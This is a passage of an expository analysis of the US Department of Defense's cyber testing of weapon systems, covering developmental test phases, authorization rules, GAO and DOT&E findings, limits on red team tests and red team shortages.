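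One method for this phase is the Cyber Table Top, which the Department of Defense's *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides* describes as a wargame-like exercise followed by analysis. Participants talk through the attacks, so they need no hardware and can start while the weapon is still being designed. The phase produces a ranked list of the attack routes that most threaten the mission, which testers use to decide where to spend their time. The list is limited by the participants' knowledge and imagination, and the discussion cannot reveal programming errors in code that has not been written.

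In phase 3, testers look for weaknesses with the contractor's help, examining components, then subsystems, then the assembled system. They set objectives for the program and technical objectives for each test, with a metric for each. They may scan software, look for insecure settings or try to break in. They produce a list of confirmed weaknesses, which the contractor can fix and have the testers recheck. The techniques resemble those of the operational testers' cooperative assessment, but phase 3 can begin with one circuit board in a laboratory.

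**Phase 4: attack the system during development.** Testers act as an adversary against a system that is complete enough to perform its functions, often on a cyber range. They use the attack routes from phase 2 and the results of phase 3 to see which weaknesses disrupt a critical function and whether earlier repairs hold. The program office learns how attacks could affect the mission while there is still some time to act. The people running the equipment may be engineers, so testers learn little about how an ordinary crew and its network defenders would cope. The two later operational assessments examine that, and their testers receive the accumulated findings.

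The phases repeat when a system changes. If the contractor replaces the command post's display software after phase 3, the analysts have to revise the map of the attack surface and the testers have to look for vulnerabilities again. The 2020 revision explained how to adapt the phases to continually updated software and rapid prototypes. It also added tests of the people who defend the system's network, and suggested contract language requiring contractors to test and to fix what the tests uncovered. In an addendum, the Department of Defense (2019) applied the same phases to military systems that run on commercial clouds.

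### Why security authorization ran in parallel

While a program worked through these phases, it also needed permission to operate. Under the Risk Management Framework, staff first categorize a system by how much harm would follow if an outsider read, altered or blocked access to its information. They then select matching security controls, which are safeguards such as a rule that somebody must review the audit logs. Engineers implement the controls and assessors check them. An authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the program monitors the controls for as long as the system is in use.

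DoD intended this process to complement testing. The *DoD Program Manager's Guidebook for Integrating the Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework* (2015) presented the framework as an improvement on compliance checklists, told managers to assume their systems would be attacked, and described the six test phases in an annex. DoD wanted assessors and testers to share their results under the motto "test once and use by all".

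Authorization still depends on whether the controls are in place, while an adversarial assessment tests whether a unit can carry out its mission under attack. In the command post, an assessor could mark the backup control as satisfied because the post had a backup and a written plan for restoring service, even though the crew took two hours to recover from the attack.

Authorization is useful because it covers systems that a red team may never attack, catches basic neglect and continues after fielding. Program managers also had a stronger reason to get an authorization than to do developmental cyber testing. Nobody was allowed to run a system without an authorization, while skipping phase 4 only meant ignoring a guidebook. With limited time and money, many managers could be expected to choose the authorization.

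### The order of 2020 and the account of 2021

On 18 November 2020, DoD issued Instruction 5000.89, which, unlike a guidebook, binds program offices. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a web page on current policy from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, traces the requirement for developmental cyber tests to this instruction and to 8500.01, the department's general instruction on cybersecurity.

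The Department of Defense added the director's existing demand for realistic cyber tests to the instruction's rules for operational testing. Managers of business systems, such as those for pay or supplies, had to write a master plan or another test strategy. During developmental testing, they had to have actual operators perform complete tasks in a controlled environment before operational testing began.

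Seven months later, the Pentagon's technical director for developmental cyber testing told an industry audience that the 2015 guidebooks were well intended but that resources were still poor or came too late (Standard, 2021, *Cyber Testing*). In Standard's account, contracts for developmental testing had come to focus on obtaining an authorization, and contractors scanned for known vulnerabilities and applied DoD's standard security settings. Operational red teams then showed that authorized systems were vulnerable, "typically to low level threat tactics".

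She also listed what programs across the board were not doing. They did not ask contractors to repeat their cyber tests, or to fix weaknesses that fell outside the authorization rules. They did not pay for adequate government testing during development or bring in the test organizations early enough. No program had to plan cyber tests for the years after fielding, and program staff sometimes refused to let testers touch the equipment they needed to attack. Standard's office was responsible for this work, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure, although wanting more testing would have given her a reason to stress the gaps.

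#### The excuses

Standard's briefing included a slide of the "11 top 10 excuses" that operational test agencies had gathered from program offices in about 2017 and 2018. Besides the two already mentioned, that DOT&E's memo was only a recommendation and that the system already had its authorization, program offices gave these:

- The guidebook was only a guidebook, so nothing required developmental cyber tests.
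- The Joint Staff's cyber survivability requirement did not apply to a mere business system, even one with users in several services.
- The program inherited its cybersecurity from another system.
- A commercial cloud provider's federal approval, under a program called FedRAMP, should cover all the testing.
- The program's master plan did not mention cyber tests.
- The program had no master plan, so it did not need cyber tests.
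- The request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid, did not cover the testing.
- Testers could not invent requirements for the program.
- Arranging the tests took too long, and the troops needed the system.

Some of these complaints were reasonable. A late test delays equipment that troops may need urgently, and a tester who demands something outside the requirements is asking the contractor to do unpaid work. Others show how easily a program office could use one omission to justify another. Managers could skip cyber tests and cite a master plan from which they had omitted them, or the lack of a plan they had never written.

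The slide gives only the account of the people whom program offices were turning away, and it does not record how often they heard each excuse. It also predates Instruction 5000.89, which ended the excuse that only a guidebook called for developmental cyber testing. For business systems, the instruction also removed the excuse of having no plan. It could do little for programs whose contracts had already left the testing out.

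### Requirements that never reached the contract

In a summary of its 2021 report, GAO wrote that contractors are responsible only for what the contract contains. DoD made the point more bluntly in its own guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." GAO examined five major programs, which Defense Daily identified as a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the five contracts had no cyber requirements when DoD awarded them, and officials added requirements later, some of them vague.

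GAO chose the programs to cover different services and types of system, so three out of five is not an estimate of the rate across all weapons. Its interviews with ten contractors suggest the problem was wider. HSToday reported that the contractors told GAO that requests for proposals commonly included phrases such as "be cyber resilient", from which they could not tell what the government wanted or how to design it.

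A usable clause must define the requirement, set criteria for accepting or rejecting the work, and establish how the government will check it. For the invented command post, a contract could state that the post must still engage at least 70 percent of a standard raid after an attacker of medium skill has gained an ordinary user's access to its network. A government team would run the test on a cyber range before DoD accepted delivery, and DoD would reject a post that fell below 70 percent. The company could design and price a post to meet that requirement.

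The contract clause has to specify the attacker's skill, starting point and available time, because no sensible company would promise to keep out every attacker. Officials also have to revise the clause when attackers improve. A senior DoD official told GAO that standardizing cyber requirements was difficult. Among the four services GAO reviewed, only the Air Force had issued service-wide guidance on putting these requirements into contracts. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write their own guidance. DoD agreed for the Army and Navy but proposed combining the Marine Corps' guidance with the Navy's.

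GAO also found that the programs it selected had carried out, or planned, more cyber testing during development than earlier programs had. That is consistent with Standard's account, since the increased testing could still be too little.

### Section 1647 and the weapons already in service

Congress addressed the weapons that DoD already owned in Section 1647 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), which became law on 25 November 2015. The section required DoD to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every major weapon system by the end of 2019, according to Defense One's *Congress Orders $200M Antivirus Scan for the Pentagon's Major Weapons* (2015). Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, reported that the department also had to develop strategies to reduce the risks it found. DoD had six months to list the systems and estimate the cost. ExecutiveGov reported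 that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, would decide which programs needed screening.

This was a survey of existing equipment. Unlike the adversarial assessment, it did not depend on a weapon reaching a purchasing decision, so it could cover aircraft and ships that operational testers had last evaluated long before. Program offices bore only part of the cost, which removed one of their reasons to resist. The authorization act permitted $200 million in spending but did not provide the money. The separate spending bill for fiscal 2016 provided $100 million, which the department had not requested, Inside Defense reported.

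Funding delays that began in fiscal 2018 pushed the Air Force's planned completion of the evaluations from 2018 to 2020, past the deadline, a spokeswoman told Inside Defense. Lawmakers followed progress through quarterly briefings on cyber operations, so outsiders know more about the schedule and funding than about what the evaluators found.

The Army budgeted heavily for cyber vulnerability evaluations in fiscal 2019, then funded a much smaller continuing effort. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of that budget line, lists $88.3 million for 2019 and $4.5 million for 2020. Funding from 2020 through 2024 totaled about $28 million, less than a third of the 2019 figure. The Army asked for $10.1 million for 2025, mainly to add red team work, and forecast about $6.5 million a year after that. The drop after 2019 would make sense if the Army had finished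 its first round of evaluations, but the figures don't measure how many weaknesses it fixed.

The continuing program, the Cyberspace Operational-Resilience Assessment - Platform, responds to Section 1647 and to Section 1712 of the fiscal 2021 authorization act. Its staff look for flaws in individual weapons and in the connections between them, because an enemy who cannot break into a missile launcher may be able to corrupt the data that a radar sends it. They share findings with the department-wide Strategic Cybersecurity Program, which can start repairs on the most serious flaws. The Army has also assigned the assessment program's red team to develop ways of testing Army AI systems against realistic threats.

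### Developmental cyber testing in 2026

Standard expected a third edition of the guidebook by the end of November 2021, along with a memo on cyber testing signed by both the developmental and operational test offices. The rewrite took much longer. In a briefing for CSIAC (2023), a DoD information center for cybersecurity, officials from the two offices showed how the six phases would become a repeating process. Cooperative and adversarial tests would run side by side, start with whatever parts of the system were ready, and include automated checks. Testers would hold a dedicated event only if they still needed data.

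DAU then announced a manual and a new guidebook for spring 2024. These would replace the six phases, and names such as "cooperative vulnerability identification", with a cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. Yet in July 2025 the Department of Defense's *T&E Companion Guides* still offered the 2020 edition. That same month, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) was already using the new name "cyber DT&E" in place of "cybersecurity DT&E".

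According to a May 2026 copy of its page, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering requires these tests for every system and service the department acquires, and for prototypes that may later join its networks. The old phases 1 and 2 are now activities that programs repeat throughout development. Teams examine the requirements, current threat, attack surface and earlier test results, identify the critical functions, and use all of this to assess mission risk.

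The tests themselves now have to produce evidence on whether a system can:

- prevent a cyber event from stopping a critical function;
- detect that something is wrong;
- determine the cause;
- report it to a person or program able to act;
- let them limit the damage, during the mission and after it;
- recover and keep operating.

Five of the six concern what happens after something has gone wrong, whereas the 2014 compliance list dealt mostly with protection. The results also go to the officials who authorize the system, as Christensen urged in 2014, and to the operational testers planning their own assessments.

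The policy also covers fielded systems, which answers Standard's complaint that nobody had to plan cyber tests for them. The requirement applies when a system's software, hardware or mission changes, or after "other changes" that a separate manual defines. The page cites that manual as 5000.UY, which looks like a temporary number, so the manual may still have been a draft. If its definition of "other changes" leaves out changes in the threat, an unmodified command post could go years without another test while attackers learn new techniques that make it easier to attack.

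## What the cyber tests found and what was fixed

By 2018 the operational test agencies had run cyber tests on dozens of weapons, but the weaknesses they found in any particular weapon were secret. That October, at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, GAO published a report that described the results without naming the weapons. The report remains one of the few public accounts of what happened in individual tests.

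### The study of October 2018

The auditors worked from July 2017 to October 2018. They read cyber assessment reports on weapons that the military had tested between 2012 and 2017, choosing at least one program from each service and a mix of aircraft, ships, communication systems and other types. All were major acquisition programs, which generally means that DoD expects to spend more than $480 million to develop each one or more than $2.79 billion to buy it, in 2014 dollars. The auditors also interviewed the services' test organizations, the NSA, outside experts and nine program offices, which they picked to represent each service and to include weapons with many connections to others.

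GAO concluded that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities. It did not publish how many reports it read or how many programs had such vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate the percentage. It warned that each example applied to only one weapon, and that a program might have fixed a weakness before troops received the equipment.

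The auditors supported their general finding with the operational test director's annual report for fiscal 2017, in which DOT&E wrote that tests consistently discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in acquisition programs. DOT&E oversees the testing of every major program, so it could see far more results than the auditors sampled. The two conclusions are not fully independent, since both come from the same body of tests.

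Most of the weapons in the study were designed before the 2014 changes, so the results are weak evidence about weapons designed under the newer rules. Test officials told GAO that until about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments because they had no cyber requirements and thought they should not be judged on security. Many people in DoD did not believe that cybersecurity applied to weapons at all.

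### Getting in and going unnoticed

In one test, a team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and interfere with the system. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one of them downloaded 100 gigabytes.

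The teams did this with tools and techniques that GAO ranked from nascent to moderate. Several weapons contained commercial or open source software that still had its default password, so testers looked the password up on the internet. Some systems partly shut down when a team merely scanned them, and in one case the team had to stop the test for safety reasons.

One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A DoD test official objected to such figures, telling the auditors that a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system, so it makes no real difference whether a password takes hours or days to break. The objection also applies to some of the times that testers record under the 2014 procedure. But guessing a password in nine seconds takes very little skill or patience, and a weakness is more serious when more potential attackers could use it.

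In testing, one weapon kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or "near-siders", DoD's term for unauthorized people who can physically reach the equipment, such as a visitor touring a ship. In another, the designers had limited what each type of user could do, as the security rules require, so an assessor checking for that control would have found it in place. But they had left the system's internal communications unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in them and log in as the administrator.

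Defenders did well in few of the published examples. One test team operated unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. Sometimes the equipment detected the intruders but the staff missed them. One intrusion detection system correctly flagged the test team's activity, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Elsewhere, system logs recorded the attack but nobody read them, and one system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

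In one test, the team rebooted the system to imitate an attack that disables a computer. The operators did not suspect anything because unexplained crashes were normal. Poor reliability, which testers had always measured as part of suitability, can therefore hide an attack.

If the operators missed an attack, the testers told them about it to observe their response. Operators who knew of an attack did not always respond effectively. In one test they spotted the intruders themselves and tried to block them, but the test team easily got around the block. In another they needed outside help to restore the system. GAO did not count how many attacks the defenders caught, so its examples show that detection often failed, and how, but not the detection rate.

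### Known weaknesses that programs left in place

Some programs did not fix the vulnerabilities that tests found. According to one test report that GAO reviewed, a program had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. The new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being implemented. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

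The study's most striking number, one fix for 20 weaknesses, comes from a single program and may be an unusually bad case. The auditors did not calculate a fix rate across programs. Not every weakness is worth fixing, but this program's were serious enough to let an attacker control the system, and the program had agreed that they needed a solution.

Fixes can also be delayed for ordinary reasons. Staff in one program were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but the weapon was so complex that fully testing a patch could take months. Programs need to test patches because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could kill people. Some weapons can be updated only when they return to particular places. As a result, troops may operate equipment with known weaknesses for long periods even when the program office is doing its job.

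Secrecy slows the repairs further. DoD usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher because an enemy could exploit them. The officials responsible for assessing weapons across the department told GAO that they could not share the specific vulnerabilities they found with other programs. Some experts said that designers were repeating flaws in new systems because nobody had told them that the same design had failed elsewhere. Officials working on one heavily connected weapon knew that a weakness in any system linked to it could make it vulnerable, but they had no information about those systems' weaknesses.

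### Officials who doubted the results

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure because of the security controls they had installed. Some of these systems had never had a cyber assessment. Officials at one DoD agency could list their controls but had no test results to support their confidence.

Some officials whose weapons had been assessed called the tests unrealistic. Officials in one program complained that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials in another objected that the testers had asked for design details, and argued that a test was unrealistic if the program office had to show the attackers where to look. The test organizations and the NSA rejected this, saying that real adversaries do not face the test teams' limits on time and money, and that the extra access let the teams imitate moderate to advanced attackers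 more closely.

The officials were right that a team given inside information cannot show how long an outsider would need to get in. But that information does not explain why nobody read the logs, why operators ignored a warning that was always red, or why programs had left default passwords in place. Giving it to the testers was also fairly realistic, since spies have been stealing weapons data from defense contractors for years.

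Program offices also have a reason to doubt bad results, because they pay for the repairs. The interviews do not show how common the doubts were, because the auditors spoke to only nine program offices and did not report how many questioned the tests.

DoD did not dispute the study in public. It sent GAO only technical comments, though the report made no recommendations. GAO counted at least 15 department-wide policies, guides and memos on weapon cybersecurity since 2014, and judged it too early to tell whether these had made weapons more secure. The new requirements applied mainly to new programs, which might not reach operational testing for many years.

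### The director's findings, 2017 to 2025

DOT&E's annual reports cover a longer period than the GAO study. In fiscal 2017, the office consistently found mission-critical weaknesses. For fiscal 2018, according to ExecutiveGov, it reported on more than 50 cyber assessments with the services and combatant commands. Defenders were fixing weaknesses by then, but attackers were finding new ones and ways around the repairs. DOT&E also saw a gap between its red teams and the advanced attackers they were supposed to imitate.

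In 2016, Gilmore wanted testers to learn how to imitate cyber attacks delivered by radio. By fiscal 2023 they could, and DOT&E reported that relatively simple attacks of this kind had disrupted critical missions.

The next two annual reports give the number of systems DOT&E judged survivable. The table combines figures from DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) with those DOT&E published a year later.

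| Fiscal year of the evaluation | Survivable | Partly survivable | Not survivable | Systems judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | 37 (31%) | 33 | 51 | 121 |
| 2024 | 3 (27%) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | 6 (50%) | 2 | 4 | 12 |

DOT&E now compares 2025 with the combined figure for fiscal 2016 to 2024, which is 40 of 132, or 30 percent. In both annual reports, it named vulnerability to cyber attack as the main reason systems fell short. Its lists of common problems for both years include systems that could not survive cyber attacks, in the same words.

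### Why the survivability share is not a cyber score

The number of systems is too small to tell whether the rise from 30 to 50 percent reflects progress. If the underlying rate had stayed at 30 percent, six or more of twelve systems would still be survivable by chance in about one year out of eight. If two of the systems judged survivable in 2025 had been judged otherwise, that year's figure would have been 33 percent.

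The survivability verdict also covers threats other than cyber attack. An armored vehicle with well-protected computers would be judged not survivable if it could not withstand a mine, and so would a command post with strong walls if any intruder could get into its network. A program could greatly improve its network security and still get the same verdict because of weak armor.

In May 2025, DOT&E issued one classified report covering several kinds of tests on the Navy's new John Lewis-class refueling ships. The Navy had tested whether a crew could do its job under cyber attack, run a trial that simulated damage from weapons, and used computer models to predict how vulnerable the ships were, although the models could not properly represent damage from underwater weapons. The cyber tests took place in fiscal 2023, so a DOT&E verdict can describe a system's security as it was two years earlier.

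The systems also change from year to year. A refueling ship, a missile and a payroll system have different networks and different enemies, and no one has adjusted the shares for the mix. DOT&E's oversight list also shrank from 265 systems in September 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because it merged some entries. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that GAO found programs had left oversight for several reasons, including completed testing, cancellation and DOT&E deciding that oversight was no longer necessary. If harder or riskier systems leave the list, the share can rise without any weapon becoming safer. Officials who oversee the tests told GAO that staff cuts had left them with more programs, often outside their expertise. GAO warned that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, although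 it did not identify a case where that had happened.

DOT&E evaluated 28 systems in fiscal 2025 but judged the survivability of only 12. For some of the remaining systems, it had already made that judgment or never planned to, and for others it lacked the data. For the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, DOT&E did not have enough data to evaluate whether the command could carry out its mission under cyber attack.

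A proper cyber score would require separate data on the cyber part of each verdict and on the attacker's skill, for comparable systems. The published totals include none of this.

### The Cyber Assessment Program in 2025

Evaluations of new weapons are only part of the evidence. The Cyber Assessment Program, which grew out of the exercise evaluations that Congress ordered for fiscal 2003, tests the networks and staff that the combatant commands and services already have. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E supported more than 70 events through it, at least one of them at every combatant command. Its breakdown adds up to 72:

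| Kind of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Effects of cyber attack on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network assessments, "purple team" events and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Physical security tests of buildings and sites | 9 |
| Long campaigns by red teams on live networks | 6 |
| Assessments of the US military's own non-kinetic attacks, such as offensive cyber operations | 12 |
| Special assessments of particular systems and tools | 17 |

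Only the first row closely matches the adversarial assessment of a weapon. In a purple team event, attackers and defenders work side by side, so defenders can fix a weakness almost as soon as attackers find it. In the physical tests, teams try to get into secure buildings to reach the computers. At several sites, they found weaknesses that gave an intruder a way into the networks and could have affected missions.

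The assessors often found problems in what happened after an attack. They found weaknesses in how ships reported and classified cyber incidents, in how the services shared intelligence about attackers within the same command's region, and in the channels for reporting incidents on highly classified networks. They also found gaps in the arrangements for sending out Cyber Protection Teams, the specialists who help defend a network. DOT&E's staff helped the command responsible for defending DoD's networks run a wargame on these issues, and the command used the results to revise its plans and identify gaps in its training.

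DOT&E also warned about cloud computing and other shared technology. Moving many missions onto one infrastructure makes it easier to share data, but an intruder who gets in can threaten all of those missions at once. Testing weapons one at a time would not reveal this risk, because the weakness is in the infrastructure they share.

Commanders were still reluctant to allow attacks that might spoil their training, but they allowed controlled, low-impact effects. This made the exercises less restricted than those of 2006.

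### Where defenders improved and results fed into decisions

The best general sign of improvement is DOT&E's report that red teams found it harder in fiscal 2025 to get into networks and stay there, though it gave no figures. In an earlier year, DOT&E found that at least one mission in each of 16 exercises was at high risk from even the least experienced attackers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Higher-level network defenders were already taking a larger part in the exercises by then, which DOT&E called a notable improvement. The fiscal 2025 report and the earlier exercise results together suggest that the easiest ways into networks have become rarer.

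The red teams may have had difficulty because defenses are stronger, because the teams have fallen behind, or both. DOT&E added that the teams need more resources to increase their capabilities and capacity.

When red teams attacked Navy ships during exercises before deployment, the crews reported more cyber incidents than they had before. DOT&E credited a team of cyber defenders that the Navy puts on board and the planned responses that the team distributes before each assessment. More reports are an improvement if crews used to miss attacks or not report them, as many operators in the 2018 study did. But the crews had received instructions shortly before the attacks, so the result does not show how they would react unprepared on an ordinary night at sea.

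DOT&E observed what it called measurable improvements at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, during a 2025 exercise. The staff had become better at combining warnings from sensors on several nuclear command networks and using them to decide whether a mission was safe to continue. DOT&E did not publish the measurements.

In other cases, the assessors contributed to a decision before it was final. The 16th Air Force, which runs the Air Force's cyber operations, planned to extend an outsourced network service from a few initial bases to the whole Department of the Air Force. It first asked DOT&E to assess the risks, and the commander used the findings when he approved the expansion. No public source shows whether the assessment changed the terms of the approval or whether he would have approved the expansion without it. Still, the command sought the assessment itself,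 whereas program officials a few years earlier had tried to avoid one.

The Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information among US forces and is a priority for the command in the Pacific, received six assessments in the same year. Assessors found potential vulnerabilities while the network was still in development, and DOT&E said that this led to early repairs. Developmental testers had been asking since 2014 for findings at this stage, when repairs are cheap. The results also helped the network get approval for equipment that passes data between networks of different classification.

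### What adding cyber to the existing tests achieved

DoD added cyber security to its existing operational tests of weapons instead of setting up a separate organization, so the results could affect decisions that already mattered. Before 2014 a program office could argue that it had nothing to test because it had no cyber requirement. Now a serious cyber weakness can keep DOT&E from judging a weapon survivable, just as armor that is too thin or a jammer that does not work can. This is probably the clearest success of the arrangement. The survivability totals are evidence that DOT&E is counting cyber security, though they cannot show whether it is improving.

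The second advantage was access to Congress. DOT&E already sent its evaluations to the defense committees, so lawmakers regularly received an official account of the cyber problems. Congress has since acted on cyber testing. The authorization act for fiscal 2023 led to a policy, issued in August 2024, under which parts of the department that buy cybersecurity products must prepare test plans and send them through the department's chief information officer to DOT&E for review. The act for fiscal 2024 called for a review of DoD's cyber red teams and a plan for them. It's hard to know how much of this Congress would have done without the test results.

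The third advantage came from measuring mission effects. A list of missing patches mainly interests the people who install them. If an attack prevents a staff from seeing incoming missiles or moving fuel, the commander recognizes the problem and is responsible for it. Commanders will also have to fight with the equipment, whereas a program office mostly sees the cost of repairing it. This may explain why the operational commands now ask for assessments, as Strategic Command and the 16th Air Force did. In 2004, by contrast, many exercises went ahead without a red team.

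### Thin evidence of improvement

The evidence that the weapons themselves have become safer is weaker. The main source on the Cyber Assessment Program's successes is DOT&E, which runs the program. The public accounts of improvement at sea and at Strategic Command contain no baseline or numbers, so an outsider cannot tell what share of attacks the Navy's crews caught. DOT&E may have good reason to keep those numbers secret, since they would help an attacker estimate the chance of success.

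Even less information is public about repairs. The summaries in DOT&E's last two annual reports count evaluations and verdicts, but not the weaknesses that testers found or the number that programs fixed, so there is no newer figure to compare with the one in 20 from 2018. DOT&E should be able to produce one, because Gilmore's 2016 instructions required test agencies to report every confirmed vulnerability, including those already fixed. Analysts could count how many of the serious weaknesses found in one year remained at the next test of the same system, and publish the share for all weapons together without identifying any of them.

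A fix rate would still leave out weaknesses that nobody had found. To see whether weapons were becoming harder to attack, testers would have to send teams of similar skill against the same system several years apart, with the same amount of time and the same starting access. GAO noted in 2018 that DoD had no permanent process for periodically reassessing fielded weapons. The newer policy requires further developmental tests when a system changes, but a test of the change would not necessarily repeat the earlier conditions, so the results might not be comparable.

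## Where the cyber tests stayed shallow

In 2018 GAO concluded that DoD probably knew about only a small fraction of the weaknesses in its weapons. GAO could not count the undiscovered weaknesses, so it inferred that the fraction was small from how DoD ran the tests. Testers playing the attackers had little time, could not touch some parts of the systems and mostly used simple methods. Some weapons had never had a cyber test. GAO noted that these weapons were not necessarily more or less secure than the others, since DoD had no evidence either way.

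### Short tests

DoD officials told GAO that most cyber assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with the system because outside events cut its test short. By contrast, the attackers behind the 2014 theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management stayed in its networks for at least 14 months.

Officials told the auditors that test teams with little time take the easiest or most effective way in and don't look for others. The program office can then fix everything in the test report and still leave attackers the routes that the team never looked for.

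Suppose a red team has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking into the invented command post in any given week. A one-week test will then end without a break-in 95 percent of the time, but an attacker who keeps trying at the same rate for a year will get in about 93 percent of the time. The weekly chance would not stay constant, since real attackers may run out of ideas or learn as they go, but a week without a break-in is still weak evidence that the post would stay secure for a year.

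DOT&E's remedy was to let some red teams work for much longer than the one or two weeks that exercises and tests usually lasted. Its *Cyber Assessment Program*, a chapter of the annual report for fiscal 2021, describes "persistent" operations in which a team explores a network quietly, gains access and then slowly extends it. DOT&E funded these operations at six combatant commands that year but admitted that they were closer to part-time, because it could not get enough planners and operators.

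Two years later, three red teams spent about six months inside the networks of several headquarters before a pair of linked exercises, according to the fiscal 2023 edition of the same DOT&E chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. They used current intelligence to choose targets. Persistent teams like these generally pass the access they gain to the red team that attacks during the exercise. This is much closer to how a foreign intelligence service works. But these operations cover networks that commands already use, so a new weapon gets little of this testing until troops have connected it to one, which may be after its operational test.

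### Networks and equipment that testers could not touch

GAO described one weapon that relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the test team had no permission to attack. Another team could not use classified networks to attack a weapon because of security concerns. In several tests, the weapon had only some of its usual connections to other systems, or simulated ones. Teams generally did not attack industrial control systems or devices without an internet connection, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

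Each of these restrictions removes a route that a real attacker might prefer. If testers simulate the link between the command post and its radar, the red team cannot break into the radar and use it to reach the post. The post might then do well because the test left out the least secure system connected to it.

DOT&E allowed such restrictions but made test agencies account for them. Under the 2016 memo, agencies that left a device out of a test were to use earlier scans or other objective evidence about it where necessary. DOT&E also told them to report as a finding any equipment that the system's documents did not list. An earlier scan can reveal a missing patch, but it cannot show whether an intruder could use that device to reach the rest of the system.

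Commercial clouds made the problem larger. In fiscal 2021, DoD was storing highly sensitive data on cloud companies' computers, and DOT&E reported that the contracts did not let the department independently test the security of that infrastructure. DOT&E wanted DoD to renegotiate the contracts. By fiscal 2023, DoD's main cloud contracts and recent legislation both required realistic assessments, but DOT&E reported that limited access to the companies' infrastructure had still prevented them.

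Several contractors offered to let DoD's red teams work with their own. DOT&E called this a positive first step but not equivalent to independent testing. A company that helps attack its own product has some influence over where the attackers look, which is why the 2014 procedure kept contractors out of the attacking role.

Incomplete tests were still common years after the GAO study. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* of its work in fiscal 2024 judged the testing adequate in 18 of 28 evaluations, partly adequate in four and inadequate in six. The inadequate share was 21 percent, up from 10 percent over the previous eight years. One reason was that some programs had not tested against all the relevant threats, including cyber attack. DOT&E also listed safety restrictions and incomplete coverage of attack paths among the limitations. The counts cover every kind of test, so it is unclear how many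 of the ten shortfalls involved cyber security.

### Safety rules and simulated attacks

Some equipment, such as the networks for commanding nuclear forces, is too important to attack in a test because a mistake would be much worse than an incomplete test. DOT&E also reported in fiscal 2023 that the staff who run these networks did not have enough spare capacity to support operations and testing at the same time.

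Commanders also still worried about spoiling their training. Every exercise DOT&E joined in fiscal 2021 had a red team, but the people in charge seldom let troops experience the effects a real enemy would cause. DOT&E warned that this gave troops and their leaders false confidence, since they had rarely had to work without the systems the red team could have disabled.

Exercise staff filled part of the gap by scripting the damage. In fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, specialists worked out what a cyber attack would have done to the mission, and exercise controllers wrote those effects into the scenario. As with a white card, commanders practice their response, but the controllers decide how severe the effect is, even if the red team really broke in. DOT&E wanted the controllers to include a wider range of disruption, closer to what an enemy could cause.

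This leaves a gap in the data on mission effects, and measuring those effects was the strongest part of the 2014 procedure. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E reported that some tests had no mission effects data because they took place during a training exercise or daily operations, where test objectives had a lower priority. A team may therefore be able to prove that it reached a server when nobody can measure how losing that server would have affected the mission.

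Testers can recover some of this by attacking a copy. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual version of some older nuclear command systems, which red teams could attack without endangering the real ones. Somebody has to check such a copy against the original, and the two may still differ in a setting or an old piece of code that nobody thought to reproduce, which is the kind of detail attackers look for.

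Another method is to reproduce only the effects of an attack. DOT&E developed tools that safely do this in aircraft flying in exercises, simulating an attack on the identification transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft to friendly forces. Crews then have to cope with the false or missing information in flight, which gives much better evidence than a written card. The method doesn't show whether an enemy could carry out the attack.

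### Too few red teams

A longer test with fewer restrictions needs more attackers, and DoD has had trouble supplying enough for the tests it already runs. In 2020 its Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published a follow-up audit of what commands had done about the weaknesses red teams reported. The audit's public record lists four recommendations as open. In one, the auditors asked US Southern Command to rank every unresolved weakness by risk, act immediately on the serious ones and put the rest in a plan approved by the command.

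The other three concern the teams themselves. The auditors wanted the Secretary of Defense to make some organization responsible for:

- working out how many red teams DoD needs and how many people, in what mix, each should have;
- setting core and specialized training standards for certification;
- identifying the basic tools the teams need.

DoD was therefore certifying red teams before it had established how many it needed. Slow repairs also use up the limited time of the teams it has. In the program that had fixed one of 20 reported weaknesses, for example, a red team got in through a weakness that an earlier team had reported, so it spent part of its visit confirming a known problem.

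In fiscal 2023 DOT&E reported that the red teams had also lost many of their most experienced and expert operators over several years and would need many years to replace them. Private companies paid more. At the same time, combatant commands were asking for more realistic exercises, which require more capable attackers. Some of the shortage thus resulted from the program's success, because this demand came from commanders who had once declined to have red teams at all.

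#### Whether more money would help

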